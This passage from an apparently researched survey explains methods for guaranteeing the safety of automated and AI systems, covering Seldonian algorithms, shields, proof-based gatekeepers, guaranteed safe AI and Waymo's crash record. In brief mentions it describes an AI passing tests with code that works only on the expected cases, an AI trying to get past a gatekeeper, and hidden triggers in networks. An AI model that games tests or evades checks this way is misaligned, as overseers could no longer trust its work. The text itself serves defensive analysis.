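The first experiment used records of 43,303 students in Brazil. Several programs used scores from nine entrance exams to predict students' average grades, on a scale from 0 to 4, in their first three semesters. The researchers defined undesirable behaviour as a gap of more than 0.05 points between the average prediction errors for men and women, and set δ at 5%.

| Method | Gap in average error (points) |
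|---|---|
| Ordinary linear regression | 0.28 |
| Neural network | 0.27 |
| Random forest | 0.27 |
| Regression with a penalty for the gap, weight 0.1 | 0.26 |
| Regression with a penalty for the gap, weight 1 | 0.04 |
| Quasi-Seldonian regression | 0.03 |

The first three methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. A penalty could fix this, but only if the user found the right weight. The quasi-Seldonian method needed only the limit of 0.05, which is easier to choose because it is in grade points, but its predictions were slightly less accurate overall.

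This experiment is weak evidence for the 5% guarantee. The researchers predicted each student's grades after training on all the others, so any two training sets differed by only one student. The 43,303 runs therefore do not show how often the method would fail on data from another year or country. The runs with invented applicants are a better test of that.

The second experiment concerned insulin for a simulated adult with type 1 diabetes. Before each meal, the patient injects

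(blood glucose − target) / CF + meal size / CR

units of insulin, where CF and CR are numbers that a doctor adjusts for each person. A meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate calls for 6 units if CR is 10, and about 7 if CR is 8.5. For this patient 10 was nearly ideal, while 8.5 often caused dangerously low blood sugar.

The doctor in the simulation allowed values of CR from 8.5 to 11 and of CF from 10 to 15. Each day the patient used a random pair from these ranges. The algorithm then evaluated 27 narrower ranges and could recommend one only with 95% confidence that low blood sugar would be no worse than under the doctor's original ranges. A comparison algorithm made the same predictions but had no such constraint.

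Over 200 simulated runs, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm never recommended a range that made low blood sugar worse. It sometimes recommended a change after a month of data, and almost always did so after six months. The unconstrained algorithm always recommended a change and often made low blood sugar worse, although its objective penalized low readings twice as heavily as high ones. It needed about 75 days of data before 95% of its recommendations were safe. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm began to recommend changes often after 100 to 150 days, so the guarantee delayed better treatment by a month or two.

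By the rule of three, 200 runs without a failure show that the failure rate is below 1.5%, well within the promised 5%. But all the runs involved one virtual patient, and the algorithm used an approximate model of that patient. Without the model, the algorithm sometimes made low blood sugar worse, though in far fewer than 5% of runs.

The experiment also had a good fallback: when the algorithm found no solution, the patient kept the doctor's original range. An algorithm that always returned "No Solution Found" would count as Seldonian, and it would not harm a patient whose existing treatment was reasonable. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may not work when someone has to make a new decision without a fallback.

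### Limits on an average

*Conformal Risk Control*, a 2022 paper by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, describes a simpler way to set a limit from data. The method applies to programs with an adjustable setting, where making the setting more cautious never increases the loss for any individual case. Take a program that marks tumours on scans. The more of the scan it marks, the less of the tumour it can miss, but the more healthy tissue it marks by mistake.

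Let the loss in each case be the share of the tumour that the program misses, from 0 to 1. Developers run the program on n scans that experts have already marked and choose the least cautious setting for which

(total loss on the n scans + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the permitted average loss. The extra 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the next scan. With 999 scans and α = 5%, the program may miss a total of 49 tumours' worth of tissue. The expected loss on the next patient's scan is then at most 5%.

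The proof requires the new scan and the old ones to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. It no longer applies if the hospital buys a different scanner or starts treating younger patients. If 1 in 50 future scans is of a new kind on which the program misses everything, the average loss could be 0.98 × 5% + 2%, or about 7%.

An average, like a total, may not show who suffers the loss. The program could meet the 5% limit by missing 5% of every tumour, which a surgeon might remove anyway by cutting a little wider. It could also meet the limit by finding 95% of tumours in full and missing the rest entirely, and the missed tumours might all be in children. Developers can calibrate the program separately for children, but that requires enough children's scans.

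The method still needs many scans to meet a very low limit. Even if the program misses nothing on the n scans, the left side of the formula is 1/(n + 1), so an average limit of one in a billion would require about a billion scans.

### Shields learned from experience

Shields that limit the probability of harm, such as the one in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025), usually rely on a world model with known probabilities. If engineers estimate those probabilities only from how often each outcome has occurred, a robot that has crossed a wet tile 20 times without slipping will appear to have no risk of slipping there.

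*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses a range for each probability instead of a single estimate, and computes the shield for the worst values in these ranges. If the ranges contain all the true probabilities, every program the shield permits stays within the limit. With enough data, the ranges become narrow enough that the shield can allow almost everything that is safe.

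The ranges must all be correct at once, which requires more data than a single range would. Suppose a model has 1,000 unknown probabilities and engineers want 95% confidence in the whole set. If they divide the permitted error equally, the upper limit on the risk of slipping after n safe crossings is about 10.6/n instead of 3/n. After 500 safe crossings, the limit is 2.1%.

The researchers tested their shields in two versions each of three simulated tasks, including a Pac-Man game, with between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each situation. The robust shields met the safety limit throughout, while shields built from single estimates often failed to meet it when data were scarce. But in one version of Pac-Man, small samples left the ranges so wide that no robust shield could meet the limit. The safety figures for each setting come from only 45 test runs, 15 for each of three trained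 programs. Even if all 45 were perfect, they would show only that the risk was below about 7%, so the evidence for these shields is mostly the proof.

The proof has a gap when harm is rare, because data can never show that an event is impossible, only that it has not happened yet. Engineers must therefore either know in advance which events are possible or assume that every possible event has at least some minimum probability. That assumption is reasonable for a slippery floor. It is much less safe for a floor that gives way once in a million crossings, because an engineer who assumed a minimum of 1 in 1,000 would soon conclude that the floor could not collapse.

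These experiments collected their data in a simulator, where a fall hurts nobody. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) consider a machine that has to learn in the real world. They assume engineers know which events are possible but not how likely they are. The program learns its task under a shield, and every 1,000 runs the engineers' software recalculates the shield from what has happened so far.

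Some violations are unavoidable with this method. At the start there are no data, so every action looks unsafe and the shield can only choose what looks least bad. A strict shield would also keep the program on the first acceptable route it found. To prevent this, the researchers have the program choose an action at random in 5% of steps, without consulting the shield. A run of 100 steps has a 99.4% chance of including at least one such choice.

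In most of the five simulations, training under the learned shield led to about as many violations as training under a shield with the true probabilities. Shielding helped most in the most dangerous tasks. In one, the program collected rewards close to a gravity well. Without a shield, the trained program crashed in 99.2% of runs and collected much less reward than it did under the learned shield, where it crashed in about 4%.

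Caution did not always make the program safer. In a simulation of aircraft avoiding each other, the robust shield left 8.3% of runs unsafe. The program had found a mediocre route early on and used it often, which produced plenty of data about it. Better routes looked riskier because the program had rarely tried them, so the shield kept it on the mediocre one. The shield also had to check far enough ahead. In a task with a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long, a shield that checked 75 steps ahead let the program take the dangerous road, and 40% of runs ended badly. Checking 100 steps ahead prevented this.

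Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, do without a model of probabilities. Their program learns to estimate the lowest future cost it could achieve after each action, and the shield uses these estimates to keep the expected cost within a budget. Costs further in the future count for less, by a factor γ per step. If no estimate is wrong by more than Δ, the expected cost during training is at most

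budget + 2Δ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, an error Δ of only 0.01 adds 2 to the limit, so a budget of 5 guarantees only that the total stays within 7. Nobody can determine Δ from the training data, because it is the largest error over all situations, including those the machine has never been in. In six simulated tasks, the method exceeded its limit only occasionally and by small amounts, while most of the rival methods exceeded theirs more often.

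The budget also limits only the average, so single runs can exceed it. In a small example in the paper, the best permitted program chooses at random between two actions, one of which takes the run over the limit.

### Estimating the risk of the next action

A program could also estimate the probability of harm before each action and refuse to act if that probability is too high. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed this in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Their method assigns a prior probability to each of many theories about how the world works, then updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as data arrive. To judge an action, it multiplies each theory's current probability by the probability of harm under that theory. It then uses the probability of harm from the theory with the highest product.

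For example, suppose theory A has a probability of 0.9 and implies that a dose will harm the patient with probability 0.001. Theory B has a probability of 0.1 and implies a harm probability of 0.5. Multiplying each theory's probability by its harm probability gives 0.0009 for A and 0.05 for B, so the method uses theory B and treats the risk as 0.5. A weighted average of the two theories would put the risk at about 0.05.

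If the true theory is more probable than any other, this estimate cannot be lower than the true risk, because a less probable theory can have a higher product of probability and harm only if it implies more harm. Bengio and colleagues show that the true theory eventually becomes the most probable if it was on the list with a prior above zero, the list is countable, the theories make different predictions, and the cases are independent and come from the same process. The result does not show how much data this takes.

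Machines that learn and act continuously rarely produce independent cases, but a weaker bound holds without independence. It uses the product of each theory's probability given the data and the risk of harm that theory predicts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds the highest such product divided by (δ × the true theory's prior probability). If the prior is 1% and δ is 5%, the bound is 2,000 times the highest product. To show that an action's risk was below 1 in 1,000, the program would need every product to be below 1 in 2 million. It would also need to know a minimum for the true theory's prior, although nobody can identify the true theory.

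Both results assume exact probabilities, which are far too slow to calculate for any realistic list of theories. A neural network could approximate them, but an error might make a dangerous action look safe. In a 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues propose training a "Scientist AI" that only explains and predicts, and using its estimates to block harmful actions by other AI systems. That would put the idea into practice, but the guarantee would still depend on how accurate the approximation is.

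Very rare harm is difficult for this method too. Suppose it initially assigns equal probability to two theories, one under which a machine never kills anyone and one under which it does so on average once in a billion hours. After a billion hours without a death, the second theory still has a probability of 27%. If the theory instead concerns a situation that has never arisen, the data do not change its probability. How cautiously the program acts then depends on the prior, which someone has to justify from knowledge of how the machine works.

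## Whether a program can be proved harmless in advance

Testing can show that a program rarely does harm, but it may miss a fault that appears only in a case nobody tried. A mathematical proof can cover every case at once, so some researchers want developers to prove a program harmless before anyone uses it. There is a well-known argument that this is impossible:

1. Whether a program is harmless depends on what it does when it runs, not on how its code is written.
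2. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of this kind. This is Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. It covers every property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack.
3. Therefore, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it is harmless.
4. Therefore, nobody can guarantee that a program is harmless.

The first premise is not quite right, because harm also depends on the world in which the program runs. Most versions of the argument avoid this problem by replacing harm with one forbidden operation, such as unlocking a safe. The last step contains a more serious mistake, because the lack of a test that works for every program does not rule out a proof about a particular program.

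### Why no test works for every program

Rice's theorem follows from Alan Turing's 1936 result on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing showed that no procedure can do this correctly for every program. Suppose there were such a procedure, D. Someone could then write a program G that takes the code of any program and uses D to check whether that program would stop if given its own code as input. G runs forever if D outputs yes and stops if D outputs no. When G is given its own code, D's output about G is wrong either way, so D cannot exist.

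A test for harmlessness would solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program M stops on an input w, one could write a new program with two steps:

1. Simulate M on w, with no effect outside the computer.
2. If the simulation ends, unlock the safe.

The new program unlocks the safe if M stops and leaves it locked if M runs forever. A test that could always determine whether a program will unlock the safe could therefore also determine whether M stops, which no test can do for every M. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, credits this use of the halting problem to Alfonseca and colleagues. Changing what the program does in the second step proves Rice's theorem for other properties.

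### Proving something about one program

A designer needs a proof about only one program, and can write that program so that the proof is easy. Suppose the last line of an insulin program replaces any dose above five units with five. If every command to the pump passes through that line, the pump will never receive a command for more than five units at once, even if nobody can predict what dose the rest of the program calculates. The same method works on the program that simulates M. If the operating system blocks the command to unlock the safe, the safe stays locked whether or not M stops.

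Nobody knows how to prove that certain individual programs are safe. Pérez-Acle describes a short one that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and unlocks the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was an open problem when the paper appeared. The conjecture holds for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸, so no practical test would find anything wrong. However, someone designing a safe has no reason to make its lock depend on the conjecture.

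### Robots that contradict their checker

Rice's theorem is about programs that turn an input into a result, but a robot's program repeats a cycle of sensing, planning and acting for as long as the robot is on. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021) give two similar results for robots in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*. They ask whether an observer who can read a robot's program and watch the robot work can always tell whether it will obey a set of rules, such as the law or a code of ethics.

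Their first theorem concerns robots with unlimited memory. It describes a robot that obeys the rules and, in each cycle, also runs another 100 steps of an unrelated calculation. If the calculation ever ends, the robot starts breaking the rules. To know whether the robot will always obey them, the observer would have to know whether the calculation ends, and no algorithm can determine this in every case.

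Real robots have limited memory, so the second theorem uses a different argument. Suppose a checking module can always predict whether the message that one robot is about to send another will be ethical, and is efficient enough to run on a robot. A programmer could then build the module into a robot that does the following when it meets another robot with the same program:

1. It asks the module whether its message will be ethical.
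2. If the answer is yes, it sends an unethical message.
3. If the answer is no, it sends an ethical one.

The module is wrong in both cases, so no such module exists. The proof applies to any module that gives the robot a definite answer, even one that is not a computer program.

Designers can avoid this result in several ways. The theorem requires the module to answer yes or no every time, but if it may also answer "don't know", the owner can refuse to use any robot it doesn't clear. The theorem for limited memory covers only modules small enough for the robot to run, so it does not rule out a checker that needs a much larger computer. The module also has to predict the message before the robot has chosen it. A runtime filter that reads the finished message and can block it avoids this problem, because the robot can no longer change its choice. The filter still has to recognize an unethical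 message, which may be hard for other reasons.

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann conclude that anyone who wants to verify properties such as harmlessness in practice should restrict the programs allowed or avoid needing to know whether a program has them.

### Safe programs that a cautious checker rejects

Pérez-Acle considers an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides which of them may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones. Each decision needs a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check. For a program that unlocks a safe, the certificate can be a number of steps, because anyone can run the program for that long and see the safe open.

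The main theorem shows that, for each of three requirements, no pair of rulebooks can sort all programs correctly. How the rulebooks fail depends on the requirement.

| Requirement | Can certificates confirm every violation? | Can they confirm every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden operation | yes | no |
| Publish the same output whatever a secret is | no | no |
| Eventually answer every request | no | no |

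A program can leak a secret bit by publishing a number if the bit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. The gatekeeper cannot always confirm this leak, because a program that has published nothing so far may just be slow. The last requirement is that the program answer every request, and no finite record of its behaviour can show that it always will, or that it will never answer a particular request.

The paper also shows how to construct a harmless program that a given rulebook can't certify. For any rulebook that never certifies a harmful program, one can write a program that searches for a certificate of its own harmlessness under that rulebook, and unlocks the safe if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the program would find it and unlock the safe, so the rulebook would have certified a harmful program. Therefore there is no certificate, the search never ends and the safe stays locked.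 One can add this program to the rulebook as a special case, but the enlarged rulebook will fail to certify another. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple checkers, and each was about 940 characters longer than the checker that failed to certify it.

Cautious checkers also reject ordinary, harmless programs. A checker that accepts only code without the unlock command will reject a program in which that command is on a line that never runs. One that also bans loops will reject most useful software. Linux has a cautious checker for eBPF programs, which are small programs that run inside the operating system's core. It accepts only those it can prove safe, so programmers sometimes have to rewrite a harmless program to get it accepted.

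In the paper's simulations, Pérez-Acle tested all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in a simple language. Cautious methods, which give a verdict only when they can prove it, settled whether the program was safe in 98.2% of cases and were never wrong. Real programs are far longer, and cautious methods can miss more safe cases as size grows. In another test, on small models of machines, the crudest check accepted 71.9% of the safe models with three states but only 47.3% of those with five.

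With a time limit, the gatekeeper can decide every case by running the program until time is up. But Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program, because a program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicts. Limited memory also makes every case decidable, but often only in theory, because even a machine with 40 bytes of memory has about 10⁹⁶ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

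Such programs seem to be rare unless someone writes them on purpose. In a sample of 2.2 million random programs, running each for 128 steps exposed every program known to be unsafe. This result is reassuring about accidental faults, but less so about code from an AI system that might be trying to get past the gatekeeper.

The last theorem in the paper is the most useful to designers. It shows that a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list containing every program it must allow and none it must refuse, so it does not have to judge every program. A hospital that uses one insulin program has to prove only that program harmless.

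### Broader claims of impossibility

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the broader claim that machine learning cannot produce a perfectly safe AI system, and supports it with five "pillars of impossibility". Whether this claim matters to a designer depends largely on the paper's definition of "safe".

In the paper's main definition, each output has a harm score, and a program is safe if its output scores zero for every input. The score depends only on the output, not on who uses it. This definition makes safety easier to achieve than the paper suggests. If software can calculate the score, a runtime filter can make any program safe by replacing every harmful output with a harmless one.

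One theorem, that safe programs are extremely rare, rests on an assumption about how many programs are safe. Programs that answer yes or no to each of 16 possible inputs can do so in 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways, and Yao assumes that only one of these is safe. If the only dangerous answer is "yes" to one particular input, half of them are safe. Rarity also doesn't determine how likely a programmer is to write a safe program, because programmers do not choose programs at random.

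Another theorem concerns neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. It states that the weights that make a network robustly safe have zero volume among all possible weights, so training would almost never find them. The proof is wrong because it uses two incompatible claims. The first is that a network's safety margin changes continuously with its weights, and the second is that an arbitrarily small change in the weights can take the margin from above the required level to below it. If the margin changes continuously and is 0.5 when the required level is 0.1, a small enough change in the weights leaves it above 0.1. The paper's own experiment is also hard to reconcile with the theorem. A program counted as safe if its probability of causing a hazard was below 1%, and 0.372% of 50,000 random programs passed. If the safe programs had zero volume,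 none would be expected to pass.

Yao proves that checking whether a program is safe for every input is coNP-complete, which means it is as hard as checking that a logical formula is true for every combination of true and false values for its variables. A formula with m variables has 2ᵐ such combinations, and every known method takes impractically long on some large formulas.

Yao acknowledges that such worst cases may be rare, but replies that a capable AI system would search for the rare inputs on which its safeguards fail. This is a good reason to require that a program be safe for every input. But the checker need not work on every program, because designers can choose a program that is easy to check. Yao's list of ways forward includes systems that are "safe by construction".

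Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that some harmful requests will get past any set of safeguards. But the statement the proof shows to be unprovable is about the length of programs that could print a request, not whether the request is harmful.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a way to build AI systems that come with proofs, which they call "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts:

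- a world model of the system and its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or a limit on the probability that it does not.

AI has been compared with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later helped reduce the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

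The verifier can check a plan that an AI system proposes without analysing how the system works. The world model can list everything people might do instead of predicting exactly what they will do, and the verifier can check that the plan is safe in every case. For a factory robot, the model might include people walking in any direction at up to 1.6 metres a second. The robot would have to be more cautious than if it could predict where they were going, but its designers would not need a theory of how people decide where to walk.

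One objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies.

A world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a less reliable model leads to a weaker guarantee. This is sensible, but the guarantee may then be too weak to be useful.

Their second reply is that an AI system that can carry out complicated and dangerous plans must predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. But Wang and colleagues point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that a model accurate enough to achieve a goal may leave out facts that matter only for safety. For example, a delivery robot can learn which corridor is fastest without learning that patients with poor balance use it.

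Wang and colleagues also warn that planning programs tend to favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a planner has 1,000 possible plans, of which 100 are dangerous shortcuts. The model classifies one shortcut as safe by mistake and the other 999 plans correctly, so it is 99.9% accurate. If every shortcut is faster than every safe plan, a planner that picks the fastest plan classified as safe will pick the misclassified shortcut.

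The third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, and it is a good reason to write the model down, but it is not evidence that anyone can make the model accurate enough.

A second objection, made by Yao, is that nobody could write a complete specification of "don't manipulate humans", so there is nothing to verify a system against. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that general notions of harm are hard to formalize, and suggest narrower specifications for particular uses. For an AI system that designs medicines, the specification could limit how dangerous its molecules may be. This answers the objection for specialized systems, but general chatbots still have no complete specification.

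Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and thereby to help persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only through verified gatekeepers.

Both plans have changed. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, explains why the programme decided not to train specialized AI systems to write proofs. General AI models were improving faster than he had expected and would soon have most of the necessary skills anyway. The programme redirected the £18 million set aside for this work to software tools for writing and checking proofs.

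By May 2026 the programme had also become less hopeful about gatekeepers. In its revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on them has become less likely. The programme, which is due to end in late 2027, now aims to make society more resilient to AI, starting with cybersecurity. One of the first projects Dalrymple suggested was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. That would be useful, but much narrower than a guarantee about the behaviour of a powerful AI system.

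### The cost of proof

Ammann cites an American military research project that tested software with proven components, including seL4, the verified core of an operating system. The components withstood sustained attempts to break into them, including some on a helicopter that can carry a crew. But such proofs have been very laborious, and the effort needed has grown steeply with the size of the system, so few developers have attempted them.

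AI is starting to make proofs easier to produce. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes computer-checked proofs. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Ammann's programme is building tools that would let large numbers of AI agents write proofs about software and machines under human direction.

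Nobody has to trust the agents that write such a proof, because a small program called a proof checker examines every step. Checking a proof is usually quick, even though finding one may take a huge search. Dalrymple says in the interview that proofs are harder to cheat on than tests. An AI system can pass a test by writing code that works only in the cases it expects the test to include, but a proof has to cover all cases.

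The objection that proofs take too much work is therefore weaker than it was when Dalrymple and colleagues wrote their paper in 2024. However, competition problems are stated exactly, whereas the developers of a new insulin pump would first have to decide what to prove, and then describe the pump and the patient accurately enough to prove it.

### What can still be wrong after a proof

*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities that more than 100 participants discussed at an AI safety conference, distinguishes verification from validation. Verification, of which proof is one form, means checking whether developers built a system according to its specification, while validation means checking whether the system meets people's needs.

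Suppose a specification requires blood sugar to stay above 70 mg/dL for two hours after each dose of insulin. A pump could be proved to meet this requirement every time and still make someone faint in the third hour, because the insulin may still be acting. More computing power would not reveal the mistake, so someone who knows how insulin works has to notice it in the specification.

A wrong world model causes the same kind of problem, as with the robot that hit a wall because its brakes were weaker than its filter assumed. Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells that one cannot deduce from the laws of physics.

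As AI takes over writing proofs, people will have to spend more of their effort checking specifications and assumptions. Ammann's plan includes tools that show people unusual cases and hidden assumptions, and monitors that compare the world model with what a machine observes while it runs. Ammann also points out that anyone who relies on a proof needs evidence that it covers the system they are using. For example, a proof about last month's version of an insulin program may not apply to the current version.

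### Proofs about neural networks

Neural networks are harder to verify than most handwritten programs, because their code does not show what each part is for. In a common type of network, each unit calculates a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs that sum, or zero if the sum is negative. Once the units that output zero are identified, the rest of the network is a linear formula that is easy to check. But a network with 300 such units could have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of zero and non-zero units. Verifiers can avoid checking every combination by calculating the range of values each unit can take.

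For example, suppose a tiny network has one input x between 0 and 1, and its output is

max(0, x) + max(0, 1 − x)

The output is always 1, but suppose the verifier has to prove that it never exceeds 1.5 without being given this fact. Each of the two terms lies between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2, which does not rule out an output above 1.5. The range is too wide because the method ignores that one term falls as the other rises.

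The verifier can then split the input range in half. If x is between 0 and 0.5, the first term is at most 0.5 and the second at most 1, so the sum is at most 1.5. The same bound holds for the other half, with the terms swapped, which completes the proof.

Splitting input ranges works well for networks with few inputs. Halving the range of each input gives 1,024 cases to check for a network with 10 inputs, but about 10³⁰ for one with 100. A verifier can split only some of the ranges, but some networks will still take too long to check.

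If a network controls a machine, designers also have to prove that a long series of its decisions is safe. Ammann writes that a direct proof may be impractical for a network that keeps a power grid stable. An alternative is to train a second network as a certificate. Like the formula for the safety margin of the robot near the wall, the certificate produces a value, and the machine stays safe if that value changes in the right way at every step. Training can find certificates that nobody could write by hand. Checking a certificate is much easier than finding one, but the check still relies on a model of the power grid.

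These methods work best when a network has few inputs and engineers can state the requirement in numbers. They cannot prove that a large chatbot never gives harmful advice, because the network is too big and nobody has a formula for harmful advice. Dalrymple and colleagues add that someone could hide a trigger for bad behaviour in a network so well that finding it would be as hard as breaking a code.

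Verifying what a large network produces is more practical than verifying the network itself. A chatbot could write an insulin program together with a proof that the program meets its specification. A hospital could then run the proof through a checker without knowing how the chatbot works or whether it has a hidden trigger.

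## What deployed machines have done

Few machines that work near people come with a proof that they are harmless, so most of the evidence about their safety comes from their record in use. Judging that record requires a baseline, and the natural one for a robotaxi is a person driving the same trips.

### Robotaxis on city streets

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its September 2026 figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June. Waymo counts every crash that involved one of its moving cars, whoever was at fault.

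| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The company builds its human benchmark for injuries in four steps.

1. It takes police records of crashes involving passenger vehicles in the counties where its taxis run, leaving out freeways.
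2. It counts the vehicles in crashes, not the crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. Waymo's own rate is of the second kind, so the benchmark has to match.
3. It raises the human rate, because drivers fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police.
4. It gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. Location makes a big difference: the benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

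The third step is the easiest to question because it applies a national estimate to a few cities. Without it, the benchmark would be about 2.56, and Waymo would still have 74% fewer injury crashes. The other two rows of the table don't include this adjustment.

The benchmark does not adjust for the time of day, although driving late at night is riskier. It also includes impaired and distracted drivers, so comparing the cars with it does not show whether they meet the UN's "competent and careful" standard. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The cars' record also partly reflects human judgment, since staff can advise a car remotely when it encounters something unusual.

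The percentages imply that three of Waymo's crashes caused a serious injury or death, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers. Three is a small number, but we can still say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 85% below the human benchmark.

Waymo does not give a separate rate for deaths because it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. American traffic kills about 1.2 people per 100 million miles, and at that rate there would be roughly three deaths in the distance Waymo has covered. News reports describe at least two deaths in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a man in another car. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then hit him.

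Both crashes began with someone else's mistake, which seems to be common among the remaining injuries. Of about 183 injury crashes in Waymo's data, 88 were rear-end collisions. These have fallen by only 48%, while injury crashes at junctions have fallen by 96%. A car that never caused a crash, which is the aim of Mobileye's RSS model, would still be in some of those 88 collisions.

The figures show a net reduction of about 841 injury crashes. They cannot show how many of the 183 crashes that did occur a human driver would have avoided, just as a drug trial cannot show how many survivors would have died untreated.

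### An outside check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, published its own comparison in July 2026. It used crash reports from July 2021 to the end of 2024, which companies must file with the US regulator, NHTSA. The reports include minor scrapes that an ordinary driver would not report to the police. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it.

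IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on. Of these, 22% met its criteria, including 64 that involved a driverless Waymo. Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, over about 50 million miles. The human rate in the same places and years was 4.06, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*, so Waymo's was 68% lower. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

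Waymo's rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample there was small. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

This benchmark depends on the researchers' judgement and the companies' own descriptions. It also makes human drivers look safer than they are if real drivers report less than a reasonable person would. The data end in 2024, so they describe older software. Still, two methods with different weaknesses found a large reduction, which is good evidence that the reduction is real.

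This evidence covers only Waymo, because companies have to report crashes but not miles, and Waymo is the only one that publishes its driverless mileage. The study found 50 reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise and 10 from Zoox, but nobody outside those companies can calculate crash rates from these counts. Teoh and colleagues add that reading every crash description by hand will become impractical as fleets grow.

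### Closed lanes and hand signals

Neither benchmark would have given much warning of Waymo's trouble on freeways in 2026, because Waymo's own figures exclude freeways and the events that led to a ban injured no one.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing by Waymo, describes how the trouble began. On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 cars. (A recall of this kind is usually a software update, and the cars stay where they are.)

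Waymo intended the update to help its cars recognize construction zones, give those zones more priority over other hazards, and slow down when they might be in one. It began installing the update on 16 June and started to return to freeways nine days later.

The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's next filing lists eight closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame that week. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to pass a highway patrol vehicle that was deliberately holding back traffic, and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

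On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway trips everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. One covers cars that may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from this and was still working on a permanent fix. The other covers junctions where a police officer directs traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and then something briefly blocked its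 view of the officer. Waymo had finished installing an update for this on 6 November.

Rivers puts the number of cars at 4,488 and says each recall appears to cover the whole fleet. Some other reports give 3,871, which is the figure from the earlier recall.

### Which assumption failed

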